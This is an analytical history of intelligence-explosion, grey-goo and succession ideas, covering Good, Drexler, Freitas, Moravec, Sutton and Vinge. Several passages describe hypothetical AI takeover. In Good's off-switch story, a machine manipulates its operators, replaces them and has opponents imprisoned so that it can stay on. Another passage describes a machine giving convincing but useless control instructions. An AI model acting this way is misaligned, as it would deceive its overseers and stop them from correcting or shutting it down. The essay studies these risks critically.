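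2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it far surpasses people.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including some better than itself.
4. It will do so, and so will each of its successors.
5. The improvements come quickly and do not shrink towards nothing.
6. Machine intelligence therefore rises far above human intelligence, and people need never invent anything again.

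Good defended premise 1 against B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, who had joked that nobody would build a machine as clever as a man because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that an average artificial mind would be a waste of money. But in a passage that Barrat reprints, he called it fairly probable that whoever could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. The figure is a guess, and Good had given a reason to doubt it in a 1962 note, where he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, like a company that has grown too large.

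The philosopher David Chalmers later found a better argument for this step that doesn't depend on a price. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of his paper, explains that if engineers reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, extending it should take them further. Programming and machine learning are probably such methods. Copying a human brain cell by cell might not be, since the engineers could succeed without learning what makes a brain intelligent. Chalmers thought that even then, the copies would soon lead to a method that people or machines could extend.

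Step 3 contains a small gap. A machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to improve on itself, just as an unusually good chess teacher may never train a pupil stronger than the teacher. Good's reasoning is still plausible, because if people could build the machine with their lesser ability, a better designer with the same resources should be able to match their work and probably improve on it. The gap is wider if the builders succeeded partly by luck, or if progress depends less on clever design than on slow experiments and new factories.

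In 1962 Good had already seen a problem with premise 4. A selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" with a better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This removes the rivalry between a machine and its replacement, but a machine that rewrites itself still risks changing what it wants. An intelligent machine might hesitate to build a successor for the same reason people should hesitate to build the machine. Premise 5 fails if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, an objection that critics took up in 1998.

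Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is also stricter than his argument requires. The machine must surpass everyone at everything, including poetry and diplomacy, but only skill at designing machines drives an intelligence explosion. An explosion could therefore begin with a machine that has large gaps in its other abilities. People who wait for a machine that meets the full definition before taking precautions may wait too long.

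In 1958 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, if anyone managed it within a century. That meant between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In a 1965 passage collected by organism.earth, he wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one had built such a machine by any of these dates.

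He was much better at predicting how people would build intelligent machines. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to perform enormous numbers of operations in parallel. In 1962 he had suggested training a machine like a baby, first through demonstrations and reinforcement, then through conversation. Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks running on parallel chips, and developers train them first on examples of human writing and then by rewarding good answers.

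### The two missing lines

The best-known sentence in the paper calls the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the full text. Vinge kept the proviso when he quoted Good in 1993, and so does Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* replace the comma before the proviso with a full stop, which makes Good's conditional claim look unconditional. MIRI's omission is odd because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has worked on the problem of control for most of its existence.

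Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. The general fear was fairly common. Burck's October 1964 *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened with the ancient idea that human devices might overwhelm and destroy their makers. Good added a reason why a single successful machine could be enough.

People who quote the paper also tend to omit its opening line: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat takes Good to mean that war, pollution and the nuclear arms race had become too complicated for human minds, so only better thinking could save people. This reading fits the paper's date, less than three years after the Cuban missile crisis, and Good's remark that the machines might solve the social problems they created, along with those created by "microbes and men".

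The most important word in that sentence is "early", and it is in tension with the proviso, because making the machine safe may take time. Suppose that without the machine the world has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year, that a safe machine would end this risk, and that a machine built today would have a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. Building it now gives a 70 per cent chance of survival. If ten years of work would halve the danger from the machine, waiting raises the chance of survival to about 77 per cent. If the work would only reduce the danger from 30 to 25 per cent, waiting lowers the chance of survival to about 68 per cent, because the other risks continue in the meantime. Good's case for haste depends on such figures, which he did not give.

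The proviso is circular as a safety plan, because people would rely on a mind much better than their own to tell them how to control it. If the machine is docile and honest, they already have most of what they wanted before they ask. If it is neither, it has every reason to give convincing instructions that don't work. People cannot easily tell good instructions from bad ones, because if they could, they would not need to ask.

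A defender of Good could reply that his condition is not quite circular, because he wrote of *keeping* the machine under control. The machine may start out docile, perhaps because its builders trained it well or because it is not yet very powerful, and people could use that period to learn how to keep it docile. They could also work in stages, using a modest machine that they understand to help check a slightly better one. The plan is reasonable, but a small chance of losing docility at each stage adds up over many generations, just as small risks would over von Neumann's long sequence of decisions.

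People can also check some answers that they could not have found, as when a mathematician follows a proof she could not have devised. The machine could put its advice in a form that allows such checking, but the most important part would concern the machine's own motives, which are much harder to check than a theorem.

A more optimistic reply is that the solution will arrive in time, as solutions to engineering problems often do. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts that progress in AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but he distinguishes those that people can rationally expect to solve from those they cannot. If control is a problem of the first kind, Good could sensibly build the machine in the expectation that a solution would come. But people usually learn to make a technology safe by studying its failures, and a failure with an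 ultraintelligent machine might leave nobody to learn from it.

These replies all depend on the machine being somewhat docile from the start. The machine cannot make itself docile, so its builders have to, and the problem comes back to Good's 1959 instruction to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

### The off switch and the motives behind it

In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good suggested an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", in which computers would help governments to cooperate. He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine in the near future was small, the effects would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980. The association he suggested does not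 seem to have existed by then.

In the same article, Good replies to people who wanted to stand ready to turn off the power. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine first recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who are not worried about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if ridicule is not enough, imprisoned or executed.

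Most of the plan requires no force, because until near the end the machine only makes suggestions, each of which could look like sound management to the person who accepts it. Wiener had pointed out that people might not know when to use the switch. In Good's story, the people who control the switch may also no longer want to use it, and the machine can influence who those people are. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

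The story assumes that the machine would try to stay on, but Good didn't explain why. It could do so without fearing death, because losing power would make it fail at almost any long task. This explanation also answers Samuel, since the machine would need no will beyond the task its programmer gave it.

Good was surprisingly calm about the worst outcome. If machines without consciousness replaced people, they would leave a "zombie world", complex but pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He valued such a world at zero. He thought that many human societies had been worth less than zero, because a few people lived in luxury while most lived in misery, so the zombie world would be preferable to those. His arithmetic is correct, but he compared extinction with some of the worst societies in history. The loss looks much greater when compared with the good future that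 the same machines might have made possible.

Giving machines good motives requires some idea of what good motives are. In 1982 Good observed that philosophers had worked on such questions for 2,500 years and were nowhere near an answer. He did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems.

This has the same weakness as the 1965 proviso, with ethics in place of control. The idea still has some merit. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) writes that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but he leaves its original motives to its designers. A machine may work out what is right without being motivated to do it, just as a fraudster can understand honesty. People could still use Good's approach if they had a machine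 that answered questions truthfully and did nothing else. Building truthfulness into a machine is a smaller task than building in a complete morality, though nobody in 1982 knew how to do either.

### "Extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. In it he recalled the opening line of the 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

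The note is known through Barrat, who got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant and friend, when he visited her after Good's death in 2009. Barrat quotes the passage directly and explains how he got it, so there is no particular reason to doubt the wording. He is less reliable on dates. For example, he dates IBM's request that Good look at the perceptron to 1960, more than a year after the lecture. In the note, which is very short, Good writes that he "suspects" his conclusion and gives one cause but no argument.

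Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is somewhat too strong. Good had named extermination as a possible result forty years earlier, and his 1965 proviso and 1970 off-switch story both describe ways it might happen. He changed his mind about which result was more likely and about what rivalry between nations would do. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines making peace on their owners' behalf. By 1998 he thought competition between countries would prevent anyone from holding the machines back, much as von Neumann had thought about bans on weapons. The end of the Cold War had also removed the most pressing reason for building the machine early.

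The passage Barrat quotes ends with a line Good had used before: "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." In 1965 the line followed his prediction about artificial nerve cells and meant mainly that the machine would be built like a brain, but in 1998 it came right after his remark that people are lemmings.

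## Drexler and Moravec: self-copying machines and successors to humanity, 1986–2004

Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that can think, but K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described a runaway process that needs only a machine that can copy itself. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed building things with molecular assemblers, machines smaller than a living cell that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions until they bonded. Manufacturing of this kind, in which machines place individual molecules and may also copy themselves, is called molecular nanotechnology.

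### What assemblers were for

Drexler started from the fact that the same atoms can make coal or diamond, depending on their arrangement. Ordinary manufacturing moves atoms in bulk, and even a transistor of 1986 contained trillions of them. Living cells are more precise. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Drexler took this as proof that molecular machines can follow a program. He expected engineers to design new proteins first and then use them to build better tools.

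In 1986 nobody could reliably predict how a natural protein would fold, and some biochemists despaired of designing one. Drexler thought design might be easier than prediction, because an engineer needs to find only some chains that fold predictably. He was right about this. In 2003 the biochemist David Baker's laboratory designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, well before AI could predict most natural shapes accurately.

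*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints a description of the assembler as a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A molecular tape would carry the instructions, conveyors would bring the parts, and the arm would add about a million atoms a second. That speed is more plausible than it sounds, because an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as fast, and some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second.

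In a foreword to the book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that such machines might provide stronger and lighter materials, better spacecraft, and devices that travel through the capillaries to repair cells, cure disease and reverse ageing. The products would be cheap mainly because assemblers could build more assemblers. The first might cost billions, but it would build the second, and after enough doublings the price of equipment would fall towards the price of energy and raw chemicals. Minsky thought that fifty years of these advances could bring more change than had occurred since near-medieval times.

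### Thirty-six doublings

The machines' ability to copy themselves also made them dangerous. Drexler assumed that a self-copying machine would contain a billion atoms, several times more than he thought it needed. Assembling a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours (36,000 seconds), one machine working alone would make 36 copies. If every copy also made copies, the population would double 36 times, to about 69 billion (2³⁶).

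A machine made of a billion atoms, mostly carbon, would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so all 69 billion machines would weigh only about a milligram, and the danger would come from another day of copying.

| Time | Doublings | Total mass if nothing slows the copying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | about a milligram |
| 18 hours | 66 | more than a tonne |
| 29 hours | 106 | more than all the carbon in living things |
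| 38 hours | 138 | more than the Earth |

Drexler imagined self-copying machines floating in a bottle of chemicals, and pointed out that they would soon run out of chemicals. He was more worried about machines that could live outside the bottle. Artificial "bacteria" able to digest almost anything might spread on the wind and destroy the living world within days. People called this scenario "grey goo".

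In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made the first systematic attempt to calculate what the doubling example leaves out, starting with raw material. Machines made largely of diamond-like carbon would have to consume living things, because the Earth's crust contains about a thousand times less carbon by weight than living things do and offers very little energy. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon, so the machines' final mass could be at most roughly a quarter of the mass of all living matter. Other elements could run short sooner, and with the designs of the time, a shortage of sulphur might have made copying up to 41 times slower.

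Living matter would also be the machines' main fuel. Because diamond stores more energy than wood or flesh, the machines might run out of fuel before they had converted all the carbon. Machines drifting at ten metres a second from one release point would also need about 23 days to reach the other side of the world, although an attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in many places.

Waste heat is the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules. On his figures, the conversion of all living matter would give off roughly 5 × 10²³ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in a month. The surface has to radiate this heat away, and its temperature follows from

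T = (P / εσA)^¼

where P is the total power of sunlight and machines together, A is the Earth's surface area, σ is a physical constant and ε is a number close to 1. If the machines finished in one day, the formula gives about 400°C. Wood can catch fire at around 230°C, so they would burn their own food.

To keep the warming to about 4°C, the machines would have to spread the work over some 20 months. In Freitas's example of a machine that copies itself in 100 seconds, in a world with an average temperature of 27°C, heat would start to slow the copying when the machines amounted to only 0.001 per cent of living matter. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months instead of half an hour.

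Freitas's heat limit is good evidence against the idea that one laboratory accident could end life on Earth over a weekend. He also thought such an accident very unlikely, because a machine that can digest every kind of organism would take long, deliberate work to design. But the limit assumes that the machines use inefficient chemistry. Drexler had calculated that ideal methods might release a thousand times less heat, though nobody had a design that could do this.

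Deliberate attacks are harder to rule out. Freitas described machines that float in the air, live on sunlight and atmospheric gases, and block the light to everything below. They could darken the sky in two days, with coverage rising from one per cent to complete in about three and a half hours. Better dust monitors might detect them much earlier, but the warning would help only if a defence already existed.

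### Sealed laboratories, shields and a head start

Drexler proposed that researchers work with assemblers only inside sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a later book from Drexler's circle, explains that a researcher could build anything inside, even something meant to be dangerous, but take out only information. Outside the laboratory, people would build only approved products.

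This would work well against accidents but much less well against misuse, because information is what a weapons designer needs. Someone could perfect a dangerous machine inside the sealed laboratory and then build it elsewhere with an unrestricted assembler. Drexler also hoped to confine machines more intelligent than people, which Vinge thought impossible.

To counter misuse, Drexler proposed active shields, automatic defences that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt germs. The shields would have to exist before the replicators did. Freitas estimated that defensive machines would have to examine roughly 10¹⁹ cells a second to inspect every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year. Whoever ran such a system would have machines inside every living animal and person, so the shield could become as dangerous as the attack.

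Drexler doubted that a ban on the research would hold worldwide, for much the same reasons as von Neumann, so he wanted cautious democracies to develop assemblers before anyone else and use their lead to build shields against attack. But the lead would help only if they used it to proceed carefully, and each month of extra testing would bring their rivals a month closer. The leader would also be unusually tempted to strike, since factories that copy themselves in hours could turn a lead of a few weeks into an overwhelming stock of weapons. Rivals who understood this might attack before the shields were ready.

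### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

All of this assumed that assemblers were possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that they were impossible. To control a reaction, he wrote, an assembler would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once. Its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

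The two men argued the point in four letters published by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without help. He added that enzymes and ribosomes already do chemistry without fingers.

Smalley argued that an assembler that used enzymes would need water, and so could not make steel, silicon or most of the other materials on which modern technology depends. If it did not use enzymes, he said, Drexler would have to explain an entirely new chemistry. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules from meeting.

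Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction but seldom the desired one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Many of the schoolchildren he had met near Houston believed in self-copying nanobots and feared them.

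Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that both of Smalley's original objections concern the placing of molecules, not self-copying specifically. Smalley also overstated the need for water, as chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any. His question about the list of reliable reactions was much better, and Drexler answered it with theory and calculations. *The New Atlantis* (2004) observed that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas rigorously. That is a fair point in his favour, though a design can also go unrefuted for a long time because nobody tries to build it.

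Nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by December 2026. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy distinguishes Drexler's goal from carbon nanotubes and folded DNA, which are also called nanotechnology but do not allow programmable manufacturing of large objects. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. The forecast looks poor, though the decade has three years left. The delay counts somewhat in Smalley's favour, but governments have funded very little of the coordinated engineering that Drexler said it would require.

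### Factories that stay where they are

In 1986 Drexler described an assembler that floated in a bottle and copied itself. By 2003 he was defending a factory small enough for a desk, with no free-moving machines inside it. He and Chris Phoenix argued that this change improved safety in their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing".

A desktop factory could build a second factory, so production could still double repeatedly. But each factory would need a supply of prepared chemicals, power and instructions, which it could not gather itself, so an escaped copy would pose almost no danger. According to Drexler's (2004) summary of the paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, systems without self-replication are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture. Manufacturers would therefore have little reason to build machines that could run out of control, and avoiding them would add no cost.

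The press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) overstated the case by suggesting that this settled the matter. Drexler still held that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, although nobody could make one with the tools of the time. The paper removes the main route to an accident, but it does little about a government or terrorist who wants a replicator and has a good factory to build it with. Drexler complained that the fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition, and he was probably right that competition was the more serious worry.

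### Moravec's children

Drexler wanted to keep people safe from their machines, but the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University was content to let the machines take over. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected machines to equal people within forty years, in perceiving and acting on the world as well as in reasoning. Bill Joy drew on Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Moravec's later book *Robot* (1999) in his 2000 essay.

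Moravec saw the change as a late stage of evolution. For most of their history, living things passed on only genes. People also pass on culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers, and which changes far faster than genes. Culture still needs human bodies to maintain it. But once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec argued, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job". He described a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

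Moravec's forty-year forecast runs to 2028. He estimated from the workings of the retina that a computer would need about ten trillion calculations a second to match a brain, and a single AI chip now exceeds that. The rest of the forecast has only partly come true. By December 2026 AI systems could out-reason most people on many difficult subjects, but no robot had a person's all-round ability to see, move and handle things. According to a 1991 note by the Austrian festival Ars Electronica, Moravec hoped robotics would be the quickest way to close this gap.

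Machines could replace humanity only if they could run mines, power stations and chip factories, as well as design offices, without people. The forecast of replacement also depends on machines competing for survival as animals do, but people still decide which machines to copy. Engineers might select for docility, as breeders did when they turned wolves into dogs.

Moravec's best reply is that the people who choose are competing with each other. If a company with human managers is slower than one without them, customers and investors may keep choosing the faster one until few humans have any part in the economy, even though nobody wanted that outcome. Replacement is therefore a real danger, but it isn't inevitable, because governments can outlaw profitable practices, as many did with child labour.

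### Growing fast enough to survive

In a passage quoted by lukeprog, Moravec admitted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and asked why anyone should rush to build them. He answered that people have little choice, because sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand. He argued that a larger and more capable culture can survive bigger disasters, and the biggest ones are rare, so a culture that grows quickly enough has some chance of lasting forever.

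The mathematics is sound. Suppose the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has yet happened, is 10 per cent a century. If the rate never falls, the chance of survival drops below one in a thousand after 66 centuries and keeps shrinking towards zero. If growth halves the rate every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent.

Most of the natural dangers on Moravec's list are rare or far off. The sun will not expand for billions of years, and an asteroid large enough to cause a mass extinction arrives perhaps once in a hundred million years. Waiting a century to make the machines safer would add about a one-in-a-million risk of such an impact. That is small compared with the benefit if the century's work lowers the danger from the machines by even one per cent. A new virus is a more urgent threat, but people can prepare for epidemics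 without building machines to replace themselves.

Moravec's argument also shifts from the dangers people face to the survival of a culture. Machines would survive a virus that killed every human being, but readers who feared such a virus presumably wanted people to survive.

### Is replacement acceptable?

Even if the forecast is correct, it does not follow that anyone should welcome the outcome, and the Ars Electronica note called much the same future a "horror scenario". Moravec welcomed it because he saw the machines as humanity's descendants. Parents expect their children to outlive them and often hope that they will achieve more. He also thought biological death was a terrible waste, since most of what a person has learned dies with the body, and he described ways of moving a human mind into a machine. On this view, some people could join their successors if they were willing to keep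 changing.

The comparison with children leaves out that children don't usually cause their parents' deaths, and that they inherit human needs and feelings without anyone having to design them. People who are alive when the machines take over also have an interest in staying alive, however admirable the machines may be.

Drexler objected to treating victory in evolutionary competition as proof of worth. He wrote that replicators able to wipe out life might be "superior in an evolutionary sense" and yet less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. Like Moravec's robots, grey goo would be a human creation that had outcompeted humanity. A defender of succession therefore has to say what makes the successors valuable. Consciousness is an obvious candidate, and without it the machines would leave Good's pointless "zombie world". Moravec believed that robots would develop a consciousness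 comparable with that of humans. If he was wrong, his case for welcoming them mostly fails, and the error would be hard to detect in time, because a machine could talk convincingly about feelings it did not have.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, which trains machines through reward, defended succession in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. He concluded that AI or technologically enhanced people will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He thought people could choose to regard the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

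Patel accepted much of the forecast but replied that kinship does very little to settle whether people should hand over power. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed at handing power to them. This is a good answer to Moravec as well as to Sutton. Someone who calls the machines children can still ask what they value and how they will treat their parents, and refuse to hand over power until there is an answer.

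## Vernor Vinge: a runaway that cannot be prevented, 1983–2007

Moravec and Sutton thought people could take pride in their machine successors. The novelist Vernor Vinge was less comfortable because he doubted that anyone could know what the successors would be like. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he wrote a column of about 900 words on it for *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

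In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints, Vinge compared the change to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. He was writing partly about a problem for his fellow science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate honestly to a future among the stars because the singularity came first. He wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

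### An empty planet

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided the problem by letting his characters miss the event. They travel into the future inside "bobbles", mirrored spheres in which time stands still, and come out to find that everyone else had disappeared in the twenty-third century. Some characters call this the Extinction and suspect aliens, ecological collapse or nuclear war, according to the *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), an academic book on science fiction.

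One character thinks the name is absurd. Almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially, people could raise their own intelligence by 2200, and by about 2250 they could probably reach any logically consistent goal. On this theory, nobody died, and people became something the survivors are not intelligent enough to understand.

The growth curves don't justify that conclusion. A civilisation that can reach any goal also has more ways to destroy itself, and an accident at its peak would leave the same empty planet. Vinge seems to have preferred the happier explanation, but his survivors were away when it happened and can't know which is right.

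Varga (1987), in *Put government in a museum*, a review of the novel, reports that Vinge wondered in his afterword whether alien species on other planets had already gone through such a change, which might explain why astronomers hear nothing from them. But silence also fits species that killed themselves or never existed. If anything, it counts slightly against Vinge's explanation, since minds with enormous powers could make themselves noticed in many ways, and every one of those minds would have to stay quiet.

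### Four routes and a 25-year window

Vinge made the case in nonfiction in March 1993, at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

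Vinge was also more confident because there were several routes. If the four were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one would succeed. But Vinge wrote that the first three all needed better hardware, and in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of the essay with notes he added in 2003, he pointed out that the fourth needed it indirectly. The routes are therefore not independent, and all four could fail if hardware stopped improving.

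Vinge also based his dates on hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising success within thirty years. So Vinge gave definite dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable.

Many specialists expected a similar window. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. But a minority suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than people had assumed. If so, the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. With power doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 66 years, until nearly 2060.

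Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that there would be a break, not just faster progress. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran those simulations much faster would differ from humans as humans differ from other animals. It could also create still more intelligent machines in even less time.

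The analogy is better evidence for a large change than for a sudden one. The rise of humans was quick only by the standards of evolution, and well over a hundred thousand years passed between the first modern humans and the first cities. Thinking can also replace only some real-world trials. A mathematician can check a proof by thinking, but a new drug has to be tested in patients, who take months to get better or worse. Faster minds should therefore speed up mathematics and programming long before they speed up medicine by the same amount. In 1998, other critics took up Vinge's claims about speed and unpredictability.

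### "If it can happen, it will"

Vinge accepted that the singularity might be impossible, but he thought that if it was possible, nobody could prevent it. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", the work would continue. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

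Vinge's argument is broader than von Neumann's, which concerned military rivalry. Superhuman intelligence might come at the end of a long series of ordinary products, such as better translation and design software. A government that wanted to stop short of it would have to ban one particular improvement that looked much like the profitable and harmless one before it.

Vinge's remark about deadly fear is the least convincing part of the argument, because an advantage tempts only those who expect to live to enjoy it. Suppose two countries could each build a superhuman machine. Put the value of carrying on as before at 0, of leading the world at 20, of living under the rival's leadership at −50 and of losing control of the machine, which would ruin both, at −100. The chance of losing control is 30 per cent if one country builds alone and 40 per cent if both race, since they will be hasty. Each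 is equally likely to win a race. These invented figures give a country the following average results:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −65 |
| **Build** | −16 | −49 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so neither gains by changing course alone, whether both are racing or both are holding back. Suppose instead that the chance of losing control is only 5 per cent in every case. Building then yields 14 even if the rival holds back, so a country should build regardless of what its rival does. Vinge's argument therefore works well for governments that think the danger is small, but much less well for those that fear it, which could reach an agreement if they could check that everyone was keeping it.

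A defender of Vinge could reply that governments and companies will never all be frightened at once, and that one confident builder is enough to produce the machine. If ten organisations could build it and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 35 per cent. This is a serious point, and it makes the cost of building important, because a project that needs huge data centres and scarce chips is open to only a few organisations and is difficult to hide. As costs fall, the number of possible builders grows and an agreement becomes harder to keep.

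Vinge's biological route is a partial counterexample to his claim that the runaway cannot be prevented. Scientists can edit the genes of human embryos, but many countries forbid them to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. After a scientist did so in 2018, a Chinese court imprisoned him. These laws have held fairly well, probably because breaking them brings so little benefit. Even a successfully enhanced child would take twenty years to grow up. Competition is hardest to resist when the gains come quickly, as they do with AI.

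Belief in the argument also makes its conclusion more likely to come true, because a country that expects its rival to build has good reason to build too. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has described a similar effect on individuals, in which people who expect a singularity start to treat haste as a virtue and admire decisiveness where they might once have seen recklessness.

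The behaviour of AI companies fits Vinge's prediction fairly well, and *Deep Dive*, a later commentary on the essay, calls him "spot on". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company at first considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release. In June 2026 it made a model of that class, Fable 5, available to everyone, describing it as a version made safe for general use. The company had delayed the product but had already built the model. It is unclear how much competition influenced the release, since the safeguards may simply have been ready. Governments have never jointly tried a binding ban on more capable AI, so the race so far is weak evidence about whether one would fail.

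### Worse than extinction

Vinge thought the new era could be "pretty bad". He accepted that humanity might die out, but this was not necessarily what frightened him most. People relate to animals in many ways, and he expected superhuman minds to relate to human-level minds in at least as many.

A superhuman mind would still have plenty of smaller jobs that needed roughly human ability. It might use human-level minds as components, some of them only to process signals. Others might be very like people, but so devoted to one task that a person who behaved the same way would be put in a mental hospital. None of these minds need be flesh-and-blood humans, yet they might be the nearest thing to humans left.

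This could happen without anyone being cruel, because a designer who wants a cheap and reliable part has no reason to include boredom or a wish for something better. Whether the result is terrible depends on whether the components feel anything. A component made to be content with its work might not suffer at all, though many people would still think something had gone badly wrong.

Vinge recalled a rule that might offer some protection. He attributed it to Good, though he could not find the source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He liked the rule, but most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is hard to say what the stronger side gains. A runaway might give the stronger side a reason to follow it, because each generation of machines could expect the next to surpass it soon and would therefore benefit from a custom of treating the weaker kindly.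 But the custom protects a generation only if its successors keep it, and they may see no reason to.

Vinge also doubted that confinement or built-in rules would keep superhuman minds safe, but by 2007 he was not convinced that such minds would exterminate people. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), he thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, since humans can think without a network. His host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, and Vinge answered, "About four hours." He was presumably joking, but the argument is weak either way, because a few thousand people would be an adequate backup and the other eight billion could not rely on it for protection.

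Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer than AI. He also expected it to be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a person. He recommended chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better ways for groups to work together over networks, and research into connections between nerves and electronics. He thought the internet was the most underestimated project on his list and might reach the singularity first.

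One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The first people to gain such abilities could use them to get further ahead. Millions of years of evolution have also taught humans to treat competition as a matter of life and death. A machine built from scratch need not have that history and might be gentler than an amplified human.

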